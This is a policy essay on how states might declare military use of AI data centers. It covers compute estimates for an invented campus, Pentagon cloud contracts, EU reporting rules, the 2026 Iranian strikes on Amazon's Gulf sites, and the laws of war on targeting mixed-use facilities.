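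The state using the data centers should make the main declaration, because only that state can connect work spread across several companies' machines with the purpose of that work. It should list its military computing abroad by host country and operator, alongside its sites at home. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles provides a precedent. The United States declared its missiles at bases in Western Europe as its own, and the host countries agreed separately to let Soviet inspectors in. Missiles are a simpler case, however, because no private company owned the launchers and rented them to other customers.

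A state that does military work in data centers abroad has the strongest motive to lie about it. Lying would be harder if operators reported the total computing that governments rent from them abroad. Jarnecki reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world cloud market in 2024, so figures from these three companies could cover a large part of that computing. All three are American, though, and China would probably suspect the US government of influencing their figures.

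### The planned AI campuses in the Gulf

In the Unit 8200 case, one company owned and ran the cloud service. The AI campuses that American companies and Gulf governments are planning would divide these roles. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes agreements that President Trump announced in May 2025 to build data centers for leading AI models in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Fifteen months after the announcement, Brookings was still discussing what would happen "if" the plans succeeded.

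The larger Emirati plan is for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, almost four times the capacity of Amazon's announced expansion for the US government. Under the 2025 plans, the Emirati company G42 would build a 1-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Its users could be anywhere.

A list of data centers in the United States would leave out this Emirati campus, although some of the leading American models might be trained there. The Emirati list would include it, so a reader who used that list to measure the Emirates' own AI effort would greatly overestimate that effort. If both governments declared the campus, a careless reader could count it twice.

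Military use would be even harder to assign. The American data-location rule would normally keep the Pentagon's own cloud data out of Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI could train a commercial model there and later deliver a copy to a classified network in the United States. The Emirati armed forces might rent machines on the same campus. The Emirati government would know how much power the site drew, OpenAI which models it had trained, and the Pentagon how it used its copy, but none of them would need to know everything the other two knew.

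The host government would also have some power over the operators. Brookings notes that foreign governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change their operations, and that the United States could come to depend on sites it cannot easily replace. For example, an Emirati demand for a list of tenants could conflict with an American company's duties to the Pentagon. Since Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, the Emirates has also had a strong reason to describe such a campus as purely civilian.

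The United States and the United Arab Emirates could settle some of these questions before the computers start running. The campus's entry could list the owner and operator separately and include a line for each government that does military work there. The Emirates' own records would not be enough to fill in the American line, so the United States would have to provide the information or agree to leave the line blank.

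## What a declaration reveals and what it leaves unknown

Once governments agree on who should declare a site, they must also decide what the declaration should include. No state has published a form for this, so the entry below is an invented example for a large commercial campus.

| Entry | What the state declares |
|---|---|
| Location | Latitude and longitude of the campus |
| Owner and operator | One cloud company |
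| Power | 500 megawatts |
| Accelerators | 200,000 |
| Classes of tenant | Commercial, civilian government, defense |
| Dedicated government halls | One, of 25 megawatts |

A rival government would learn the most about military use from the declaration's lines about tenants and government halls, but those lines are also the hardest to check.

### Location and owner

A campus of this size is easy to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, which it equates with 10,000 H100 accelerators. Data centers are recognizable by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site may occupy a fairly small building yet need rows of cooling towers that normally serve much larger ones. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-meter container.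 The 10-megawatt figure rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. In that study, an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it.

A list of locations is therefore most useful for small sites, and only if the state also asserts that the list is complete. Governments would also need to define what counts as a site. The European Union collects yearly reports on data centers for its energy policy, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires a separate report for each data center on a campus. Without a rule like this, one government could declare a campus as a single site while another divided a similar campus into eight, each too small to require declaration.

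Outsiders can also learn from public sources who owns most leading AI chips, but finding out where the chips are is much harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15 percent of the chips, although it is limited to big facilities that public documents and satellite images can confirm.

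Readers of a declaration can infer little about military use from the owner's name, since the same company may serve video gamers and an air force. They can infer even less when other companies run the computers, as planned in Abu Dhabi. The EU form has entries for both owner and operator.

### Power and accelerators

The power entry needs a definition because it could mean the size of the grid connection, the demand of the installed equipment, or the electricity the site used. A new campus may have a 500-megawatt connection while half its halls are still empty. An outsider can estimate the size of the connection from permits and from satellite images of the substation and transformers, but would find it harder to tell how many machines are running.

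The local utility knows how much electricity the campus uses, but a foreign government would need the utility's cooperation or a spy to find out. Even with that figure, a large, steady load doesn't prove that a site runs AI. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. This ambiguity matters less for a known data center, and inspectors could determine its electricity use by reading the meters.

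A rival without inspectors cannot count the accelerators inside a data center, so it would have to estimate the number from the power supply and a guess about which chips the company bought. The accelerator count would therefore be the declaration's most useful entry for judging the site's capacity, provided it gave the chips' model as well as their number. Inspectors could check both. They would also want to know whether the count included spares and chips still in their boxes, because a company filling a new campus may have tens of thousands of these.

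### Tenants and government halls

Outsiders can learn something about tenants from contract announcements, court cases and leaks, but they can seldom learn which building a tenant uses. The declaration above would confirm that defense customers use this campus, but not whether they rent one rack or 100,000 accelerators.

The EU form sorts data centers into three types: those that serve only the company running them, those where customers install their own equipment, and those that rent customers the machines as well. Almost any commercial cloud campus would be the last type, whether or not its customers include an army, so the category reveals little about who uses the site. Where customers bring their own equipment, the regulation lets the operator collect those customers' figures through an anonymous internal system.

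A state's declaration is more useful when it says that a category of tenant is absent. "No defense tenants" is a strong claim because a single contract could disprove it. The wording would have to cover defense contractors and AI companies that sell their models to ministries.

Dedicated government halls can sometimes be identified from outside. A separate building may have its own fence, power feed and building permit, while a caged room inside a commercial hall has none of these. A foreign inspector might be able to measure the power entering a classified hall but would probably not be allowed inside. A declaration would also have to divide "government" use into narrower categories. Amazon, for example, gave a single total of 1.3 gigawatts for an expansion covering all its government regions, classified and unclassified. Even if a hall is declared for military work, some military work may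 be done elsewhere.

### How much a 500-megawatt campus can compute

A rival could use the power entry to estimate how much computing the campus can do, but it would have to make several assumptions.

| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the whole campus | 500 megawatts | Declared |
| Overhead ratio (total power divided by the power that reaches the computers) | 1.25 | Assumption |
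| Power for the computers | 400 megawatts | 500 ÷ 1.25 |
| Power per accelerator, with its share of the server and network | 2 kilowatts | Assumption |
| Accelerators | 200,000 | 400 megawatts ÷ 2 kilowatts |
| Useful operations per accelerator | 10¹⁵ per second | Assumption |
| Operations by the whole campus in 30 days | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 seconds |

An operation is one addition or multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

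The chip assumptions roughly fit Nvidia's GB200 systems, which cloud companies bought in large numbers in 2025 and 2026. A rack with 72 accelerators draws about 120 to 130 kilowatts, or up to 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator, and equipment outside the rack adds a little. Each accelerator can perform at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that, which gives the table's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

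Other assumptions would change the estimate, and the overhead ratio alone can vary a good deal. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary of draft EU rules by the law firm Linklaters, lists grades from A, for a ratio of 1.15 or lower, to G, for a ratio above 1.90. With the same 2-kilowatt accelerators, the campus would hold about 217,000 at a ratio of 1.15 and about 132,000 at 1.90. A new AI campus is likely to have a ratio near the lower end of this range.

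The choice of chip matters more. If the company had filled the campus with H100s from 2022, it would have about 350,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, for a total of about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If it had instead used a newer chip that drew 3 kilowatts and performed 3 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the campus would hold 133,000 chips and perform about 10²⁷ operations in the same period. A rival that knew only the campus's power could therefore misjudge its output by a factor of about three. Knowing the number and model of the chips would remove most of that error.

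Based on the figures in the table, a fifth of the campus's accelerators could perform 10²⁶ operations in a month. A twentieth of them, or 10,000, would take a little under four months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. So a military user with only 5 percent of this campus could, between one January declaration and the next, complete a training run as large as those behind some of 2026's best commercial models.

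The comparison shows what the hardware would allow, which is more than most armed forces could do with it. Anthropic has researchers, training data and methods that a defense ministry may lack, and a training run normally follows many smaller experiments that also use computing power. A ministry could also skip the training by obtaining a finished commercial model. Still, the comparison shows that a military share of 5 percent at a very large site can be large enough to worry about.

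### The range of possible military use

If a rival knows a site's declared capacity but nothing about the military share, the capacity doing military work at any moment could be anywhere from zero to the full declared amount, or 0 to 500 megawatts for the invented campus. The entry for defense tenants shows that military use is sometimes above zero, but that use could be as little as a single server.

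If the rival has also verified that all military work stays in dedicated halls with capacity *D*, military use lies between 0 and *D*. For this campus, that is 0 to 25 megawatts, a twentieth of the earlier range. Actual military use may be lower than *D*, since the halls may be half empty or may also serve civilian agencies.

The rival could measure the hall more easily than it could confirm that no military work runs in the other 475 megawatts. Without evidence of that, its upper limit on military use is still 500 megawatts. The United States could not show this under its current practice, because the Defense Department allows much of its unclassified work to run in ordinary commercial halls. Even if the United States honestly declared every classified hall it has, the upper limit on its military use of commercial sites would hardly change.

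The most capacity a country could have in military use is the sum of the limits for its declared sites and all the capacity it has left undeclared. Hidden sites therefore matter more, proportionally, when a rival has better assurances about the declared ones. A state with ten campuses like the invented one might declare 5,000 megawatts and hide another 100, perhaps in ten sites of 10 megawatts, at the edge of what satellites reliably find. If the declared campuses could do any amount of military work, the hidden sites raise the national limit from 5,000 to 5,100 megawatts, or by 2 percent. If a rival has verified that military work at the declared campuses stays in their 25-megawatt halls, the hidden sites raise the limit from 250 to 350 megawatts, or by 40 percent.

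Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that analysts could not trace the owners of about a million leading chips worldwide. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They think a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule one out. Baker and colleagues accordingly separate the task of accounting for the use of known data centers from that of confirming that there are no hidden ones. They regard satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as staff interviews and whistleblower programs.

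Ranking sites by declared capacity can also put them in the wrong order for military use. Suppose a commercial campus of 1,000 megawatts has a military share of 2 percent, and a research center of 100 megawatts has a share of 60 percent. The campus would rank first, although it uses only 20 megawatts for military work and the research center uses 60. The order reverses whenever the smaller site's military share exceeds the larger site's by a greater factor than their capacities differ, as it does here, where the shares differ by a factor of 30 and the capacities by a factor of 10.

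El Capitan, the classified supercomputer at Livermore, draws about 30 megawatts. If all of its work counts as military, a 1,000-megawatt commercial campus would match it by devoting 3 percent of its power to military work. Without knowing each site's military share, nobody can say which deserves more attention.

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. A state that declares 20 gigawatts and uses 1 percent of it for military work uses 200 megawatts for that purpose. A state that declares 4 gigawatts and uses 10 percent for military work uses 400 megawatts. The first state could switch more capacity to military use in a crisis, so its rivals have good reason to care about the total. But the total doesn't measure the size of its current military program.

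### What even an accurate military share would miss

Even if a rival learned the exact military share of every site's computing, it would not know what the military was using that computing for, and some of the most consequential tasks need very little computing power.

Reading intercepted phone calls is one of them. Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that stored recordings in the Netherlands, reportedly aimed to collect a million calls an hour. Reading every transcript as it arrived would take about 330 accelerators, if a three-minute call comes to about 600 tokens of text and a language model performs 200 billion operations for each token it reads. This estimate also assumes that each accelerator achieves only a tenth of its training speed, because inference often uses chips less efficiently. The 330 accelerators are less than 0.2 percent of the invented campus, so their share would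 appear as zero in a declaration rounded to the nearest percent. Transcribing the calls would take some more computing, but probably not enough to change that result.

A much larger share could be harmless by comparison. For example, an army could use 5 percent of the campus to forecast the weather and simulate how truck engines wear out.

Even if the task were known, a record of machine-hours would not show which model or data was used. Two analysts' offices could use the same number of accelerator-hours, one with an outdated model and the other with the best on the market. Data can make an even greater difference. A program that looks for missile launchers in satellite images needs many examples of real launchers and experts to label them. A country with years of its own imagery could get more from 500 accelerators than a country without such imagery could get from 5,000.

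The armed forces must also be able to use what the computers produce. Ukraine's Delta system is useful because soldiers and drones constantly feed it reports and units at the front can see the results. A military with ten times the computing power but poor radio links, or with commanders who ignore the software, might gain less. Likewise, the number of people using GenAI.mil doesn't show whether the Pentagon fights or plans better.

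Finally, the same capacity can do more each year. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Kaplan wrote that such improvements have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in what models can do. If they halved the computing needed for a certain military model each year, a training run that occupied 10,000 accelerators for 116 days would take 58 days the next year and 29 the year after. The state could truthfully file the same declaration in all three years.

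New chips can make declarations misleading in the opposite direction. If the company replaced its 200,000 accelerators with 133,000 of the newer ones assumed above, the declared number would fall by a third while the campus's output doubled. A reader who looked only at the count could mistake this expansion for a cutback. This is another reason to declare the chip model or convert all chips into equivalents of a common one, as Koopmanschap and Barten do with the H100.

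### What contracts and budgets add

A rival could instead try to infer the military share from public spending. The Pentagon's main contract for commercial cloud services, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), is a good test because it covers every classification level and officials discuss it openly. The department awarded it to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, with a ceiling of $9 billion.

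The $9 billion ceiling is the least informative number because JWCC is an "indefinite-quantity" contract, which sets the terms on which the department may place orders up to a maximum. In 2025, MeriTalk quoted George Lamb, a senior Pentagon technology official, as saying that orders had reached $2.7 billion. Perez's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* later put the total at more than $3.9 billion as of the end of a fiscal year, probably the one that closed in September 2025. That is about 43 percent of the ceiling, so treating the ceiling as military spending would have overstated the amount by a factor of more than two.

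The orders give a rough upper limit on the department's accelerator use. They amount to about $1.4 billion a year. If the department had spent all of it on renting accelerators at $3 an hour, it would have bought about 470 million accelerator-hours a year, enough to keep 53,000 accelerators running continuously. That total, across all four providers and all their sites, is about a quarter of the number at the invented campus. The real number must be far lower, because customers use cloud contracts mostly for storage, databases, ordinary servers and technical support.

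The contract suggests that the Pentagon's purchases through JWCC were small compared with the commercial AI industry, at least until 2025. It doesn't show that the department's total use was small. When JWCC began, only Top Secret work had to go through it, and services such as the Air Force had their own cloud arrangements. Lamb said he could count what came through JWCC but that "there's a lot more out there". Perez reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency also runs ten data centers of its own in the United States and overseas. Purchases by intelligence agencies, the nuclear weapons laboratories and defense contractors would mostly appear elsewhere, if they appeared at all.

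Officials have also divided the total by classification level. Lamb put about 50 percent of the orders at unclassified, 30 percent at classified and 10 percent at Top Secret, for a total of 90 percent. A year later, the program's manager told a conference that most of the workload was at impact levels 5 and 6, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026). The two statements are compatible because level 5 is unclassified, and Lamb was describing money while the manager was describing work. Neither statement shows where the work ran or how much of it was AI. Perez notes that the agency also would not break down the orders by military service.

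The contract that will follow JWCC is likely to be harder to interpret. In September 2026 the agency asked for offers on a successor worth up to $21.6 billion, according to Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*. The ceiling is 2.4 times the old one, but the yearly maximum rises by only about a third, because the new contract allows ten years of orders and the old one was due to run for about five and a half. Customers throughout the federal government will be able to use it, so some of the money in this "warfighting" contract may pay for civilian work. The agency also plans a companion marketplace for smaller suppliers. Some of them will presumably run their software on another company's cloud, which would put another company between the named supplier and the data center.

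The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the government's procurement database for its report *Cloud Computing* (2026). GAO found the records too imprecise to total what 24 agencies, including the Defense Department, had spent on cloud services, and it left the amounts out of the report. One difficulty is that federal purchasing rules still don't define cloud computing. A foreign analyst using the same database is unlikely to do better.

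The Pentagon's research and engineering office estimates that it knows about only 70 to 80 percent of what the armed services are developing in fields that include AI, according to another audit reported by The Washington Times (2026). The estimate covers development programs, not data centers, but it suggests that an official could compile a declaration in good faith and still leave out a fifth of the relevant projects. A rival who discovered the omission could not easily tell whether it was deliberate.

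Spending records are more useful for checking a specific claim. If a state declared that a company had no defense customers, one contract notice could disprove it. Several years of orders can also show a trend if the accounting rules stay the same. These records would help China more than the United States, because China can read American contract notices and congressional audits, while much less information of this kind is public about the Chinese armed forces.

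### The European Union's data center reports

The nearest thing to a working system of declarations is a set of EU rules designed to save energy. Operators had to send their first reports on individual data centers by September 2024, and they now report every May on the previous calendar year. The rules cover any data center whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, that is only 250 accelerators, about a twentieth of the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

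An EU report contains much of what a basic declaration would:

- the name, owner, operator and type of the data center, and when it opened
- its location, by municipality and not by street address
- the power demand of its computing equipment, averaged over the year if it changed
- its floor area, and how much of that area holds computers
- the electricity used by the whole site and by the computers alone, with power from backup generators measured separately

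The two electricity figures would let a reader calculate the overhead ratio instead of guessing it. But the form has no line for the number of accelerators or the identity of tenants, so a foreign government could use it to get a good estimate of a site's power but would learn almost nothing about the site's military use.

Other governments can't see the individual reports. The EU regulation gives each member state access to the reports from its own territory and the European Commission access to all of them, and it requires both to keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The Commission publishes only national and EU totals, on an online dashboard. Journalists have challenged this secrecy. *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Lighthouse Reports, September 2026) describes their complaint to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention,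 a treaty on access to environmental information.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023) exempts from reporting any data centers "used for, or providing their services exclusively with the final aim of, defence" or civil protection, but this wording is ambiguous. Because "exclusively" comes after "used for", a literal reading could exempt any data center that is used for defense at all, including a commercial campus with one army tenant. If "exclusively" applies to the whole phrase, only purely defense sites are exempt and a mixed-use site has to report.

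The narrower reading of the exemption seems to be the usual one. Denmark's order, published on the official legal site Retsinformation, moves the word *udelukkende* ("exclusively") to the front, so it clearly covers both parts. The industry association EUDCA tells operators that the exemption applies only if defense is the site's exclusive function. This makes sense for an energy law, since the broader reading would let a cloud company escape the rules by renting a rack to a ministry. An operator in another EU country could still argue for the broader reading.

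On the narrower reading, the rules omit the sites that would interest a rival most and include mixed sites without identifying their military part. They also treat two similar arrangements differently. If an operator gives the army a separate building on a commercial campus, that building may count as its own data center and go unreported, but if the army gets a locked room in a shared building, the room's electricity is counted in the building's total. A reader would not learn how much electricity the army used in either case.

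The EU may soon publish more about individual sites. Under the draft that Linklaters describes, each data center would receive a public efficiency label, with the first due by August 15, 2027. In an earlier version from the European Commission (2026), the label would show the site's name, type, operator and location. The Commission formally put the scheme forward in September, starting two months of scrutiny by the Parliament and the member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Campaigners wanted members of the Parliament to object because the scheme would leave the confidentiality clause in place, according to WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026). There appears to be no public report yet of how the scrutiny ended.

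The labels could unintentionally help reveal defense sites. These sites would be exempt, so a large data center that was visible from the air but had no label would attract attention. The operator might have failed to report, but a foreign intelligence service would still have a short list of buildings to examine.

EU law now requires commercial operators across 27 countries to measure these facts in a standard way and report them to governments every year, which is the most encouraging part of the EU system for the design of declarations. Two rival states could borrow the definitions and exchange the results confidentially, but they would have to add entries for accelerators, military tenants and dedicated halls.

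### What a declaration does achieve

A declaration of capacity limits how much military computing a planner has to fear from a rival. Without reliable figures, the planner may assume that the rival has several times the computing it really has. If the rival declares 5,000 megawatts and the planner's own intelligence broadly supports that figure, secret reassignment cannot produce 20,000 megawatts of military work at those sites. This upper limit is most reassuring for small sites and for countries with little computing. For the United States or China, it is so high that it hardly reassures a pessimistic planner, unless verified limits on individual halls lower it.

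Declarations also provide a baseline for noticing change. Suppose the invented campus declares a government hall of 25 megawatts one year and 100 the next. The rival still doesn't know what runs there, but it can ask about the increase, and it would learn something even from a refusal to answer. It can also check the declarations against its own satellite images. If they show new cooling equipment for 100 megawatts while the declared power stays the same, either the equipment is not yet running or the declaration is wrong. However, a baseline only helps detect changes in the facts a declaration covers, so a basic declaration would not have shown a change like Venado's move to a classified network.

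A state that makes a false declaration also gives others a statement they can later disprove. From 1987, the Soviet Union filed yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, but left out its enormous secret biological weapons program. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist from the program, defected to Britain and described it. The British and American governments confronted Moscow, and in 1992 Russia admitted that the program had existed. The declarations had neither stopped nor revealed the program, and its exposure depended on one well-placed person deciding to leave. But once Pasechnik had talked, Moscow had to explain its false declarations as well as the laboratories.

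Declarations about data centers have to be specific for leaked documents to disprove them. Almost no leaked document could disprove a government's declaration that a campus is "predominantly commercial". But if the government declares that defense accounts used no more than 10,000 accelerators there in any week of the year, a single invoice for 12,000 in one week would show that the declaration is false.

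## Why declaring military use can expose a site to attack

The more precisely a state declares its military computing, the more it helps an enemy choose targets. This risk was mostly theoretical for commercial data centers until March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf. UNIDIR calls the strikes the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

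### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at neighboring states that host American forces. On March 1, its Shahed-136 drones, which explode on impact, hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" both, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes started fires and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

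Accounts differ on whether Iran was aiming at a third Amazon site, in Bahrain. Amazon said a drone had struck near it, and RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a London defense think tank, attributes the damage to debris. UNIDIR lists all three sites as targets. Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports a claim by Iran's Fars news agency that the Bahrain strike was deliberate. Amazon was well placed to know where the drone landed but not its intended target, and Fars had a motive to present a near miss as a success.

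The strikes disrupted about 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. The digital rights group SMEX says the affected businesses included the taxi and delivery platform Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the software provider Snowflake.

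Some customers lost data permanently. Amazon divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of buildings meant to keep the region running if one fails. In September Amazon told customers it could not restore data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the Emirati zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the design could withstand. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported Amazon's statement that most customers of its Emirati sites had resumed operations in other regions.

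Iranian state television said the attacks were meant "to identify the role" of the data centers in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran also accused the US military of running intelligence analysis and war simulations there.

Neither Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, nor UNIDIR's commentary found public evidence that these data centers supported military operations. The Pentagon's data-location rule would normally have kept its cloud data out of them. If any armed forces used the sites, Just Security thought they were more likely to be running AI close to the fighting, where delays matter, than storing data.

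### Later strikes in the Gulf and in Tehran

The facts of the later attacks are harder to establish. According to a Georgia Tech timeline, the Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon data center in Bahrain on April 1, and Iranian state media claimed a strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day. Oracle and the local authorities denied the Dubai strike, according to Statement's *Middle East*.

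On July 21, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain. Euronews (2026) reported that Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not responded. Satellite images showed extensive damage, according to Egypt Independent, though some of it may date from the spring.

The Guards gave different reasons at different times. They described one strike on the Bahrain site as punishment for assassinations, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. Iran presented the July attack as retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The only one of these reasons that concerns the site's use came in another statement, carried by NDTV, in which the Guards called it an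 "intelligence data centre" that served the American army.

American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, according to Moffet and Travers in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. SMEX attributes this account to civil society reports, which linked one of the sites to the Revolutionary Guards. On March 11, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah, according to Georgia Tech's timeline. The United States had sanctioned the bank for helping to finance Iran's defense ministry, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

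These accounts may partly describe the same events. There is less evidence than for the first Amazon strikes, because no owner in Tehran appears to have published anything like Amazon's damage reports.

### When an attacker may lawfully strike a data center

The main rules on targets are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined it, but customary law with much the same content applies to them.

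A data center is a military objective, meaning an object that an enemy may lawfully attack, only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The important words for data centers are "use", meaning what happens there now, and "purpose", meaning intended future use.

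A site can meet the test of making an "effective contribution" to military action fairly easily. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, the contribution need not be direct, though other legal manuals require it to be real and not speculative. A Just Security article argues that the test depends on the work done in the building, not the owner's contracts. Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon therefore didn't make every Amazon data center a military objective.

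The military advantage has to be concrete, though it need not be immediate. Cloud providers usually keep copies of data at several sites, so an army may lose little if one is destroyed. UNIDIR holds that backups should not affect the decision on whether an attack offers a definite advantage. Just Security agrees that the advantage exists despite backups, but considers it smaller, so it can justify less civilian harm.

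An attacker in doubt about a data center's status must treat it as civilian. Buzatu (2026) points out in *Bombing Clouds* that the attacker must also do everything feasible to check beforehand. An attack launched to find out what a data center is for, which is how Iranian television described the March strikes, would break this rule. Attackers don't need absolute certainty, however. According to Just Security, how much doubt is acceptable depends partly on the value of the target and on how much civilians would suffer from a mistake.

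An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. For example, it might be able to disable the military accounts by hacking, or hit only the part of the building that holds the military servers. Both rules cover only the harm an attacker can foresee, and outsiders rarely know which hospitals or water utilities depend on a particular building.

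### Three sites under the same test

Suppose a data hall runs software that finds missile launchers in drone video and sends their positions to commanders in a current war. The hall meets both conditions, because the software contributes to the fighting and its loss would hinder the commanders. The enemy would still have to weigh the harm to civilians and look for a less destructive way to disable the software.

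A site that stores personnel records is much less likely to qualify as a military objective. Just Security gives the example of records on civilian government employees who have nothing to do with military capabilities, such as the park rangers of the US Army Corps of Engineers. Losing those records would not affect military action, even though the account belongs to the army. The answer could be different if the army were using records on reservists to call up troops.

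The hardest case is a site that trained a model now used elsewhere. The Intercept cites an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana, whose 500,000 chips helped build Claude, the model American forces reportedly used in the war with Iran. Just Security argues that past training is not enough to make a site a legitimate target, because the military already has its copy of the weights and destroying the data center would not stop anyone from using the model.

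Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international law specialist at Harvard, told The Intercept that a site could become targetable if it was still training a model used in military operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects. Training the next version raises the question of "purpose", which, according to Just Security, requires near certainty about future military use. A general commercial model that a defense ministry might license next year would probably not meet that standard, but a version that a company was training under contract for the ministry would come much closer, even on the same rented machines.

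The test also casts doubt on the legality of Iran's July attack in Bahrain. According to TechSpot, Amazon's region there had been offline for months. It could hardly have made an effective contribution to American operations unless some military equipment was still running out of public view. Iran might have argued that Amazon would repair the site for military use, but it would have needed evidence of that plan.

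### Two views of a mixed building

Suppose a building holds 40 megawatts of servers. Two megawatts, in a locked room, run targeting software for an air force, and the other 38 serve banks, shops and hospitals. A missile would probably destroy or disable all of the servers, since fire spreads and they share power and cooling.

Under the prevailing reading of the law, the entire building is a military objective. The United States and Israel conclude that an attacker need not count damage to its civilian parts as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that those parts still count when the attacker judges proportionality and chooses precautions. This table applies the two views, as Just Security describes them, to the example:

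| Harm from the strike | US and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of the 38 megawatts of civilian servers | Does not count | Counts |
| Injury to technicians or people nearby | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to neighboring civilian buildings | Counts | Counts |
| Foreseeable deaths because hospital software fails | Count | Count |
| Bank customers unable to see their accounts for a day | Does not count | Does not count |

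Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of service with no physical consequences can ever count as harm, or whether data is itself an "object". If data is an object, the ICRC view would also require the attacker to consider the permanent loss of customers' files, as happened in Bahrain.

Moffet and Travers go further than the ICRC, arguing that an attack on a mixed data center may be indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, because a missile cannot hit only the military servers. They rely partly on the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how the law applies to cyber operations. The manual treats a cyberattack on a mostly civilian data center as indiscriminate if the attacker could have used a more focused cyber weapon. That reasoning is weaker support for a ban on missile strikes, because an attacker with no narrower option could reply that the building itself is a specific military target.

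The layout of a site matters under either view. The American and Israeli position applies at least to objects that an attacker cannot hit in part, but opinions differ on whether it covers larger areas, such as a military base with civilian buildings inside it. If the air force's servers were in their own building 300 meters away, there would be a much stronger case for treating the commercial building as a separate civilian object.

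### The defender's duty to separate

Under customary law, defending states must also take all feasible precautions to protect the civilians and civilian objects under their control from the effects of attacks. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and a state may consider the success of its own military operations when judging this.

Just Security identifies three ways to apply this duty to data centers. A state can keep military work out of any data center that serves civilians, as South Korea has tried to do with a dedicated defense data center. If it needs commercial providers, it can put classified military data in physically separate facilities, such as Amazon's container data centers. If neither is possible, it can avoid sites that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records.

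Even if logical separation protects each tenant's data from other tenants, it does little to protect civilians from a missile. This weakens the legal case for running a military campaign's planning software on servers shared with ordinary businesses, even though cloud security rules may allow it.

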